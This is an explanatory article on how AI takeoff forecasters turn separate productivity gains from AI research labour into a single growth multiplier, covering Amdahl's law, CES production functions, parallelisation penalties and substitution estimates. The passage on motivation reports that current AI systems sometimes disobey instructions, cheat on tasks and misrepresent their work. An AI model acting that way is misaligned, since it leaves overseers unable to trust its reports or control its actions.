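# Combining separate AI productivity effects into growth multipliers for takeoff forecasts

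## What is a growth multiplier, and which effects of AI go into it?

A growth multiplier is the factor by which AI raises the pace of research or the amount of output, compared with the same organisation or economy without AI. Forecasters use it to estimate the length of an AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems go from matching human experts at some kinds of work to far surpassing them at nearly all of it. They usually estimate the gain from each source separately, then combine the gains into a single number.

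Suppose one effect of AI would by itself make a laboratory work 3 times as fast, and another would make it work twice as fast. If the effects multiply, the laboratory works 6 times as fast. If the gains add, it works 4 times as fast, because the effects add 200% and 100% to its original speed. If both effects relieve the same constraint, such as a wait for available computer chips, the total is lower still, perhaps no more than 3x, because time saved by one effect can't be saved again by the other.

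### The comparison with a company that has no AI help

The most explicit definition comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the research behind AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. It compares two versions of one company. One uses AI to speed up its work on algorithms, while the other may not, and neither may expand its computing power by more than roughly 1%. The AI R&D progress multiplier is the number of weeks the company without AI needs to make the progress that the company with AI makes in one week.

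Researchers at the company without AI can still experiment on models and use them to generate synthetic training data, since AI research needs models to study. But they can't use AI to think of experiments, rank them or code them. The size of the human staff is also hypothetical. Kokotajlo and Lifland project staff and computing power from historical trends, as if automation had never changed them. A multiplier of 5 in 2027 therefore means five times what this projected workforce would achieve, which may differ from five times what the actual staff in 2027 would achieve.

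The definition is hard to apply when the multiplier is very large. A multiplier of 100 means that one year of work with AI produces what people alone would need a century to produce. But people may never be able to make some discoveries without AI, and for those the multiplier would be infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they are not sure how to handle this.

### Research input, software progress, AI progress and economic output

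A claim that AI makes things "10 times faster" can refer to any of four quantities. Research input is the labour that goes into research. Software progress is the rate at which algorithms, data and training methods improve. Overall AI progress includes both software progress and the growth of computing power. Economic output is what the wider economy produces with the resulting systems.

Research progress can speed up far less than research input grows. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, considers an AI workforce equivalent to 900 times the human labour in AI research. Its median estimate is that software would then improve 8 times as fast. The speed-up is smaller than the increase in labour because extra workers running in parallel get in each other's way, and the computing power for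 experiments does not grow with them.

Converting a multiplier for software progress into one for overall AI progress lowers it again. Forethought assumes that software has recently accounted for half of AI progress and computing power for the other half. If software progress becomes 10 times faster while computing power grows at its old pace, overall progress is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast. If computing power stops growing, overall progress is 5 times as fast. Forethought's simulations hold computing power fixed, so a result of "3 years of progress in 1 year" means six years of software progress in one year.

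Economic output is tied even more loosely to AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives economic output a production function (a formula that calculates output from amounts of inputs) separate from those for algorithms and AI capabilities. It also distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as skill at optimising AI training, from the broad ones that most economic work requires. Narrow capabilities could improve very quickly without changing the rest of the economy much.

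These distinctions already affect how people read real data. The AI company Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, calculates that this would make a researcher about 2.8 times as productive, if coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and a line of code is worth as much as it was then. Using a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that also counts computing power as an input, Kwa gets a speed-up of about 1.8x for research and development as a whole. All three figures can describe the same company in the same quarter. In April 2026, Anthropic had written that AI's effect on its overall pace of progress was "well short of" a doubling. Kwa thinks this probably does not contradict his 2.8x, which measures a researcher's output rather than the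 company's progress. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

### Level gains and growth gains

A tenfold gain can also refer to either the level of output or its growth rate. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, a level gain of 10x multiplies output by ten once, and growth then continues at 2%. A growth gain of 10x leaves output unchanged on the first day but raises growth to 20% a year. After one year, the economy with the growth gain is only about 18% larger than it would have been without it, but after a little over 14 years it overtakes the economy with the level gain, and the gap keeps widening.

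*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) uses both kinds of measure for physical production. It estimates, very roughly, that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human manual workers, and it labels this a one-time gain. For the later stage, in which robots build more robots, it gives a doubling time instead, tentatively on the order of a year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Multiplying the tenfold gain by the change in doubling time would give a meaningless number.

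A research multiplier can count as a growth gain or a level gain, depending on what it is applied to. A multiplier of 5 makes software improve five times as fast, which is a growth gain for the stock of software. For the pace of research it is a level gain, because the pace jumps once and the multiplier doesn't determine how it changes afterwards. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, therefore separate the initial speed-up from acceleration. In their example, 200 units of input yield 20 units of output, of which 2 are reinvested, so inputs grow by 1%. Once inputs have doubled to 400, output must have doubled to 40 for growth to stay at 1%. Growth speeds up if output has more than doubled and slows down if it has less than doubled. They define r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles once, so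 progress accelerates when r is above 1. Human population met this condition for most of history. Doubling from 200 million took about 1,100 years, while doubling from 1.6 billion took 60. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for AI that works only on AI software.

A lab can therefore have a multiplier well above 1 without self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think this is the case today. In their calibration, acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure of how capable AI models are, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9%, though they believe it has been rising.

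### The component effects

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the automated workforce as larger, smarter and faster than the human one. Other accounts divide the matter more finely, and between them they supply seven possible gains and one loss:

- Serial speed: a worker who goes 30 times faster finishes a year-long chain of steps, each of which must wait for the one before, in about 12 days.
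- Parallel labour: more workers can pursue more ideas at once and put more thought into each experiment, although some of them will duplicate each other's efforts.
- Fewer limits on hiring and working hours: a company can start more copies of a model without recruiting anyone, and the copies work through nights and weekends.
- Skill: if every worker matches the best human researcher, the company makes fewer mistakes and gains in research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.
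- Motivation: AI workers could keep to the company's goal without getting bored or leaving for a better offer.
- Allocation of talent: managers can put copies of their ablest worker on whichever project matters most that day.
- Less wasted compute: AI workers can find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it once the result is clear, so that the same chips yield more knowledge.
- Near-identical workers: copies of one model share its blind spots, and forecasters enter this loss as a factor below 1.

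The support for these effects varies considerably. The case that AI can greatly increase the number of workers is fairly direct. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems do expert-level research at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on the automation of the major American laboratories, more modestly forecasts effective workforces in the hundreds of thousands within a few years. On working hours, *Exponential Shift* (2025) estimates that people work 33% of the time and digital labour nearly 100%, which caps the gain from longer hours at about 3x.

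Steady motivation is the effect with the weakest support. The Hyperdimensional essay assumes a workforce whose only objective is to make itself smarter, but Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. A forecaster who adds a bonus for steady motivation is assuming that developers will fix these problems.

Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* disagreed about how much they would gain from wasting less compute. Some expected little from fewer bugs and stopping experiments earlier, while others thought the effect could be very significant. The interviews suggest larger gains for small experiments than for large ones, because coding time makes up most of the cost of small experiments, and researchers start large ones only after removing most bugs at a smaller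 scale.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, Greenblatt and Lifland consider the labour effects in reverse, starting with a slower company. Their imaginary SlowCorp is like a normal AI developer but has 50 times less serial time, a fifth of the workforce and no researchers above the median. They guess that the normal company would need at most about a tenth of the time to match SlowCorp's progress. They then imagine AutomatedCorp, which has 50 times more serial time, 50 times more workers and only world-class researchers. Expecting SlowCorp to fall far behind gives some reason to expect AutomatedCorp to pull far ahead. The inference is loose, however, because SlowCorp would run short of labour first, while AutomatedCorp may run short of chips.

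### The superhuman coder, the superhuman AI researcher and ASARA

A growth multiplier applies to a particular level of AI, so forecasters tie it to a milestone. AI 2027 uses a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher. Forethought uses ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), which *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* defines as AI that can substitute for any remote research worker. This definition doesn't specify the number or speed of the systems, but the later Forethought paper does.

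| Milestone | Work covered | Skill | Speed | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Coding tasks in AI research | Best human coder | Completes tasks 30x faster | 30 per human researcher |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research | Best human researcher | Completes tasks 30x faster | 30 per human researcher |
| ASARA | All AI research | Equal to the person replaced | Thinks 30x faster | 30 per human researcher |

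The milestones are less alike than they look from the 30s in the table. AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher raises everyone to the level of the best person in the company, whereas ASARA reproduces the existing mix of good and middling researchers. Forethought considers ASARA closer to the superhuman coder, which excels at coding but lags in research taste. The speeds also measure different things. A system that thinks 30 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish, whereas a 30-fold speedup in completing tasks already includes any waiting within the task.

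The baselines also differ. Forethought measure their speed-up against the pace of 2020–2024, while Kokotajlo and Lifland measure theirs against a projected company without AI help. The gap between Forethought's median of 8x for ASARA and AI 2027's 25x for its superhuman AI researcher therefore reflects differences in the AIs' skill and in the baselines, as well as any disagreement about how strongly AI speeds up research.

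### From the multiplier to a date

Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff model starts from the time that people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, and divides it by the multiplier. Their median for the step from the superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, which is vastly better than any human researcher, is 19 years of human work. At a constant 25x this would take 19/25 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. But they expect the multiplier to climb from 25 to 250 along the way. If it climbs exponentially with the work done, the calendar time is

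(19/25) × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 ≈ 0.30 years,

which agrees with the median of 0.3 years from their simulation. Had they set both multipliers half as high, the answer would have been 0.6 years. An error in the multiplier carries over in full proportion. The same holds for Forethought's model, in which a doubled initial speed-up makes the whole process run twice as fast.

Revisions to the AI 2027 model show how much such assumptions can change a forecast date. Its successor, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts the full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later, in significant part because its developers now assume smaller speed-ups before that point. A later update also accounted for the training that a company must do before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Training time matters for results like the 0.3 years above because a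 long training run can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. A single run would use up most of the 0.3 years unless developers shorten such runs or keep improving one model after its main training.

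## When should separate gains be multiplied, added or capped?

The right way to combine gains depends on how the work is organised. If AI makes every experiment quicker and more informative, the gains multiply. If it speeds up two unrelated projects, the gains add, weighted by each project's size. If a necessary step stays slow, that step caps the total gain.

### Gains that multiply

Multiplication is correct when every gain scales the same quantity and the size of each gain doesn't depend on the others. A lab's weekly progress, for example, is the number of experiments it runs times their average value. If AI triples the number and doubles the average value, progress becomes 3 × 2 = 6 times as fast. But suppose the lab triples the number by testing ideas it used to reject. The extra experiments are worth less than the old ones, so the average value rises to perhaps only 1.5 times its old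 level, and progress becomes 4.5 times as fast. The gains still multiply, but a forecaster can no longer estimate the gain in value separately from the gain in number.

A gain often reaches research progress only through intermediate steps, and it can shrink at each one. Cunningham and colleagues measure each step by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Elasticities multiply along a chain of steps, and they add where several chains lead to the same result. For example, if 1% better algorithms make AI models 0.6% more capable, and 1% more capable models raise the pace of discovery by 0.5%, the chain has an elasticity of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If these elasticities stay constant, algorithms that are 10 times better raise the pace of discovery through this chain by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2.

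### Gains that add

Gains that affect separate parts of output should be added, with each weighted by that part's share of the total. For example, a company might get 60% of its output from software and 40% from consulting. If AI doubles software output and raises consulting output by half, total output becomes 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.8 times what it was. Multiplying 2 by 1.5 would give 3x, which is a larger increase than in either part.

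In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a version of this rule for whole economies. According to Hulten's theorem, if markets are efficient, a 1% rise in one industry's productivity raises total output by 1% times the ratio of that industry's sales to GDP. The theorem is exact only for very small changes, because industries supply each other and a large gain in one changes the ratios used as weights.

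Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives a similar result for research. In a lab that divides a fixed budget between tasks for machines and tasks for people, a 1% rise in machine productivity raises the pace of research by 1% times the machines' share of spending. Labour accounts for around two-thirds of research spending in American and OECD figures, which leaves at most a third for machines. Extending this rule to a tenfold improvement in machines would give 1 + 9/3 = 4x. Jones's full formula gives only about 1.7x, if tasks depend on each other as strongly as he reports for the median scientific field, because the lab needs to spend a smaller share of its budget on machines as they improve, so further improvements matter less.

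Growth rates also add when the quantities themselves multiply. AI progress depends on the product of computing power and software efficiency. If each triples every year, the product goes through two triplings a year. If software then improves 9 times as fast, it triples nine times a year while computing power still triples once. The product now goes through ten triplings a year instead of two, so progress is 5 times as fast. The weighted sum from the previous section gives the same answer, 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.

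### Amdahl's law and the dispute over AI 2027

Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to predict how much faster a program will run, covers work in which only some steps speed up. If steps that take a share p of the time become s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose that coding takes half of a 100-hour project and becomes 100 times faster. The 50 hours of coding shrink to half an hour, the other 50 hours remain, and the project takes 50.5 hours. The speed-up is 100/50.5, or about 1.98x. Even instantaneous coding would only bring it to 2x.

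In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the software engineer Steve Newman used this law to criticize the AI 2027 scenario's multipliers, which rise from 5x for the superhuman coder to 2,000x for an AI that far surpasses people at every cognitive task. Newman argued that such numbers are possible only if almost every detail of AI research speeds up, including data cleaning, the design of evaluations and the management of training runs. In the discussion below his essay, he gave an example of 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the workload. If AI gives little help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays slow, and the speed-up can't exceed 100x.

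AI 2027's forecasters had already answered a simpler version of this objection. They imagined that implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and that AI doesn't speed it up at all, but that AI is much better than people at choosing experiments. They concluded that the multiplier could then exceed 2, and the arithmetic supports this. If everything except implementation took no time, the lab would run twice as many experiments, and if each were also worth three times as much, progress would be 6 times as fast. Amdahl's law doesn't rule this out, because it limits how quickly a lab can finish a fixed list of work, and better choices change the list.

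Newman replied that overall progress is not simply the product of progress in every activity, and that a lab can't make up for every slow step by choosing better experiments. He also expected AI to learn to implement experiments long before it learned to choose them well. One of the AI 2027 forecasters disagreed. He wrote that research taste raises the value of the work as a whole and isn't tied to many distinct activities, and he expected a shorter delay between the two skills.

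Their arguments are compatible, and together they show how much research taste would have to contribute for a forecast to hold. If Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 2x, a multiplier of 5 requires experiments to be worth 2.5 times as much on average, and a multiplier of 25 requires them to be worth 12.5 times as much. Whether better taste could achieve that is an empirical question that can't be settled using Amdahl's law.

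For the later milestones, the definitions matter more than the arithmetic. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in the same discussion that a superhuman AI researcher by definition matches the best people at any task that would otherwise hold the work back, and works 30 times faster. Newman's ten hard-to-accelerate activities would then go 30 times faster too, raising the cap from 100x to 3,000x. Newman accepted that he had applied Amdahl's law mainly because he misunderstood the milestones, but he still thought an AI with such broad skills would take longer to reach than AI 2027 assumed. Greenblatt considered AI 2027's multipliers too high, but argued that once AI can do all the work, only a shortage of compute can justify a cap.

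Amdahl's law does still apply to a superhuman coder, which automates only part of the work. Even there, the cap depends on whether the lab can change its mix of tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the ceiling for a lab with unlimited AI labour for some tasks and a fixed human staff for the rest. If only people can do a share h of the tasks, research can go at most

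(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

times as fast as it would with people alone. Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 they can't make up for each other at all. If people must do half of the tasks, the ceiling is 2x, as under Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central assumption, it is 5.9x, because the lab can rely more heavily on whatever AI does well. If people must do only a tenth of the tasks, the ceilings are 10x and about 370x. Tadepalli leaves out the compute that experiments need, so the true limits could be much lower.

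### A production function for labour and compute

Extra researchers, human or artificial, don't bring extra chips. To model work that needs two such inputs, economists often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the pace of research, L is labour and K is compute, each measured relative to its present level, so all three start at 1. The weight a is the importance of labour at that starting point. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how well one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

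The formula contains the earlier rules as special cases. When ρ = 1, the inputs add, each multiplied by its weight. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, L^a × K^(1 − a), in which the weights are exponents that shrink each gain before the gains multiply. When ρ is negative, the scarcer input caps output.

Suppose labour increases 900-fold, as in Forethought's specification of ASARA, with equal weights, unchanged compute and, for simplicity, no parallelisation penalty. In the Cobb-Douglas case, research becomes 900^0.5 = 30 times as fast. At ρ = −0.2, 900^−0.2 is about 0.257, so the bracket is about 0.5 × 0.257 + 0.5 = 0.628. Raising this to the power of −5 makes research about 10 times as fast. At ρ = −1, research becomes 1/(0.5/900 + 0.5), or just under 2, times as fast.

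The ceiling follows from the same formula. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, which leaves a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/ρ). This equals 0.5^−5 = 32 at ρ = −0.2 and 0.5^−1 = 2 at ρ = −1, while the Cobb-Douglas function has no ceiling.

| ρ | σ | 10% more labour | 900x labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 4.9% faster | 30x | No ceiling |
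| −0.2 | 0.83 | 4.9% faster | 10x | 32x |
| −1 | 0.5 | 4.8% faster | 2x | 2x |

For a 10% increase in labour, the three cases give almost the same result. The effect of a small change depends on the weights, as in Hulten's theorem, while the effect of a very large one depends mostly on ρ. A lab could therefore measure the benefit of a slightly bigger workforce very accurately and still not know whether 900 times more labour would make it 30 times faster or only twice as fast.

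A ceiling can also be too high to matter. At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 32x, and a lab would need about 14,000 times as much labour to get halfway there. At ρ = −1, 9 times as much labour gets it nine-tenths of the way to the ceiling, which is 2x.

The equal weights are also an assumption. Tadepalli cites an estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending, which implies a labour weight of one-third if companies divide their budgets efficiently. With that weight, the same 900-fold increase gives 9.7x in the Cobb-Douglas case, 4.2x at ρ = −0.2 and 1.5x at ρ = −1. The ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32x to 7.6x.

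Ceilings are higher if a lab can move money from one input to the other. In an example from Jones, machines account for a third of spending, ρ is −1 and the machines become infinitely productive. If the lab kept its budget for people unchanged, research would go 1.5 times as fast. But the machines no longer cost anything, so the lab can spend its whole budget on people instead of two-thirds of it, which yields another 1.5x, for a total of 2.25x. Most such shifts are impossible in forecasts of a software-driven takeoff, because these hold the number of chips fixed, but a lab could still move chips from running AI workers to running experiments.

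### From component gains to one multiplier

This suggests that a forecaster should first decide which input each gain enlarges, then multiply the gains within each input, and then put the enlarged inputs into the production function. Thirty times as many workers, each working 30 times as fast, supply 900 times as much labour. If AI also wastes less compute, so that the same chips support twice as many useful experiments, that gain counts as an increase in compute.

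Putting a gain in the wrong place can change the answer considerably. The table starts with 900 times more labour and applies a further 2x gain in three different ways, again with equal weights.

| ρ | 900x labour alone | Further 2x in labour | Further 2x in compute | Final result doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 30x | 42x | 42x | 60x |
| −0.2 | 10x | 12x | 18x | 20x |
| −1 | 2.0x | 2.0x | 4.0x | 4.0x |

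At ρ = −1, adding labour no longer raises the pace by this point, while doubling useful compute doubles it. So a modest improvement in how well compute is used can raise the pace more than a huge increase in the number of workers.

A gain should double the final result only if it makes both labour and compute twice as productive. Research taste may come close to this, because a better-chosen experiment makes better use of both the researcher's time and the chips. That is why AI 2027 could treat taste as a multiplier on everything. Faster coding doesn't make better use of the chips, except where it also prevents failed runs.

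The production function gives the pace of software progress. The forecaster then adds the weighted growth rates of software and computing power, as before, to get the pace of overall AI progress.

### How well can labour replace compute?

The procedure is only as reliable as the value of ρ, or equivalently σ, and researchers have little evidence on it. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, assumed that σ equals 1 for scientists and compute and checked how well this fitted their data. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

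Whitfill and Wu estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from how companies respond to prices. When chips become cheap relative to wages, a company should buy far more compute per employee if labour and compute can easily replace each other, but hardly any more if it needs them in fixed proportions. Using the raw quantity of research compute, they estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, halving the price of compute relative to wages leads companies to use about six times as much compute per employee.

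They then replace raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

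The estimates diverge because, relative to wages, compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If chips become 3 times cheaper while the largest models need 10 times more compute, a full-sized experiment costs more than 3 times as much as before. Over these years companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. If the input is measured in raw compute, they bought much more of it as its price fell, which suggests that compute can replace labour. But if it is measured in large experiments, their spending share grew even though the price rose, which suggests that companies couldn't do without these experiments.

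This difference greatly changes the growth multiplier. With equal weights, 900 times as much labour would make research about 300 times as fast if σ = 2.58, but no faster if σ = 0.

Neither estimate is secure. The raw compute version uses better data, but if it were right, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't change the result, and doing so changes the result completely. The version with large experiments relies on a rough assumption that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in every year. Whitfill and Wu took this ratio from one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Applying it everywhere amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments stayed constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did not. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of their equation, so the very close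 fit to the data is weak evidence that the equation is right.

Their checks widen the range further. Estimates with raw compute run from 0.89 to 2.77, and those with large experiments run from −0.77 to 0.13. The 0.89 comes from a different calculation of compute prices. Because it is below 1, compute would eventually cap progress, but the cap would be high. With equal weights, 900 times as much labour would make research about 15 times as fast.

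Which estimate is closer to the truth depends partly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If results at a thousandth of full size carried over reliably, a lab could run a thousand informative experiments with the compute needed for one at full size. Chan and colleagues' suggested ways around a compute shortage include better extrapolation from small experiments, methods that rely less on compute, and algorithmic advances that need no experiments. But they note that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, brings large benefits at high training compute and fairly small ones at low compute, so researchers who tested it only at small scale could have underrated it.

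Some of the disagreement comes from using σ for different things. Tadepalli's σ describes how well AI labour can replace human researchers across tasks, and he writes that nobody has estimated it. His value of 0.61 comes from GATE, a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI, and other growth models use 0.5 or 0.67. These values draw on studies of capital and labour in whole economies. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing σ exactly would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. His model contains no experiment compute, so this result doesn't show how much substitution between labour and experiment compute matters.

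Jones relies on a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields that estimated ρ at about −1 in the median field (σ = 0.5). That study compared the contributions of different people to joint work, so it provides little direct evidence about chips. Jones also notes that his computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This supports a low ρ for economics, where calculation is one task among many, but it is weaker evidence about AI labour that could take over nearly every task.

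Better data could settle some of this. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI workers. Those figures would replace the assumed ratio of one-third. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure substitution directly. The trials would have to change the amount of labour or compute by a large factor to be informative, because a 10% change has almost the same effect whether ρ is 0 or −1.

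## What does each effect of AI labour contribute on its own?

A combined multiplier can be no more reliable than the estimates of the separate gains that go into it. *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023), which models how AI automation feeds back into AI progress, estimates four of these gains, assuming AI that can do virtually all cognitive work. Faster thinking contributes about 10x, which Davidson derives from a formula, and working without sleep or leisure contributes 3x, based on the length of the working day. Raising everyone from average to top productivity contributes about 100x, based on a comparison of incomes. Better motivation contributes 2x, but Davidson gives no derivation for this figure.

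### Serial speed and parallel labour

Thirty copies of each researcher, all working 30 times as fast, supply 900 times as much labour but speed up research by a factor of less than 900. The size of the gap depends on how much of the extra labour comes from speed and how much from the number of copies.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) compares research with manufacturing to explain the loss. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but a lab that doubles its researchers gains almost nothing if the second team repeats the first team's discoveries, because everyone can already use them. Extra researchers only help if the lab can split its work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

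Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect and usually model it with an exponent, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1. Multiplying the number of researchers by N multiplies the pace of research by N^λ. Extra speed avoids this loss. A fast researcher sees the result of one step before choosing the next, just as a slow one does, and so can finish the same chain of steps sooner. If nothing else holds the work up, the gain is

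speed × number^λ.

The table applies this formula to three ways of enlarging a lab, relative to its present staff.

| λ | 30x staff, normal speed | 900x staff, normal speed | 30x staff, 30x speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8x | 7.7x | 83x |
| 0.4 | 3.9x | 15x | 117x |
| 2/3 | 9.7x | 93x | 290x |
| 1 | 30x | 900x | 900x |

At any λ below 1, the fast team falls short of 900x but beats 900 ordinary researchers. Davidson's 10x measures this advantage. He compares 1,000 people with one AI system running at 1,000 times human speed, which the researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman consider possible. Both put in 1,000 years of work a year. With λ at about 2/3, Davidson's best guess, the 1,000 people make research 100 times as fast and the single system makes it 1,000 times as fast, a ratio of 10. The 10x is therefore a gain in the pace of research, on top of the gain from 1,000 times as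 much labour. To get the same 10x by hiring, a lab would need about 32 times as many people, because the penalty applies to them too.

A company can use the same chips to run more AI researchers or to run them faster. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with 10 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, that uses a fifth of them to run AI researchers. They assume the company could run 10 million researchers at human speed or 200,000 at 50 times human speed. If the company would otherwise employ 4,000 people, λ is 2/3, and research speed depends only on labour, the larger workforce would make research about 180 times as fast and the smaller one about 680 times as fast. The real difference would be smaller, since slower systems use chips more efficiently.

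Other things do matter, most of all the time that experiments take. Trammell points out that a training run has serial depth, meaning that many of its computations must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. Suppose a year-long project includes a three-month training run. Researchers who do everything else 30 times as fast would finish the project in about 3.3 months, a speed-up of 3.6x.

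Running AI researchers also takes chips away from experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses, very roughly, that AI labs use 10% of their computing power for experiments, and argues that experiments are what limits research. If so, a lab should run AI researchers only if their ideas are better than those of its best people. This conclusion is too strong if extra labour can make up for some lost experiments. In Greenblatt and Lifland's example, the AI workforce uses a fifth of the chips, so even if progress were proportional to the remaining compute, the lost compute would slow progress by only 20%.

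### How large is the parallelisation penalty?

Forecasters' values for λ are mostly judgements. Davidson uses 2/3. A participant in the discussion of Greenblatt and Lifland's essay says 0.4 is about the harshest penalty he has heard of, and believes it comes from studies of software engineering. Greenblatt and Lifland's own numbers imply an exponent of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees, but only 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. A falling exponent is plausible because each additional worker has more colleagues whose work they might duplicate.

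Historical data can't easily settle the value of λ. In the growth model that Davidson uses, if research input grows steadily, the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of input equals λ × r, where r measures how strongly technology responds to accumulated research after allowing for duplication. Suppose input has grown by 20% a year and technology by 40%. Then λ × r is 2, which fits λ = 1 with r = 2 just as well as λ = 0.5 with r = 4. Both pairs also give the same long-run forecast if input growth rises to 30% a year, although a lower λ delays the response. But they give very different forecasts for a sudden jump in input. If a lab gets 900 times as many researchers overnight, its pace rises 900-fold with λ = 1 and 30-fold with λ = 0.5. A forecast of full automation therefore depends on λ itself, not just on λ × r.

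Trammell objects to the exponent itself because it implies that a lab can reach any pace with enough researchers. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. He adds a limit based on what he calls parallelisation technology, meaning the tools for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Effective research input is then the smaller of the available research effort and the amount these tools can put to use.

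Suppose λ is 0.5 and a lab has enough tools to keep at most 100 times its present staff usefully busy. Its pace can then rise by at most 100^0.5 = 10x. That limit still applies if the lab runs 900 or 90,000 times as many researchers, although the exponent alone would give 30x and 300x.

The ceiling moves as the tools improve. If the tools improve at least as fast as effective research input grows, Trammell's model gives the same result as a conventional one. If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than the technology under study, progress still accelerates, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration.

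Trammell hasn't measured where the ceiling is, and he thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. His argument is a reason to distrust extrapolation to huge workforces, but it doesn't provide a lower multiplier to use instead.

AI workers could also face a different penalty than people do. New copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without onboarding, so Trammell expects switching from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. But he considers the copies' shared blind spots a severe limitation today, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr together. He expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

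An experiment could replace some of this guesswork. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. This would help separate duplicated effort from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, two effects that the historical data mix together. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly the ceiling rises.

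### The slow-corporation argument

Greenblatt and Lifland reason upwards from SlowCorp, an imaginary company with too little labour, because no lab has yet had 50 times the staff working at 50 times the speed. The three companies in the thought experiment have the following resources.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
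| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | As at leading AI companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

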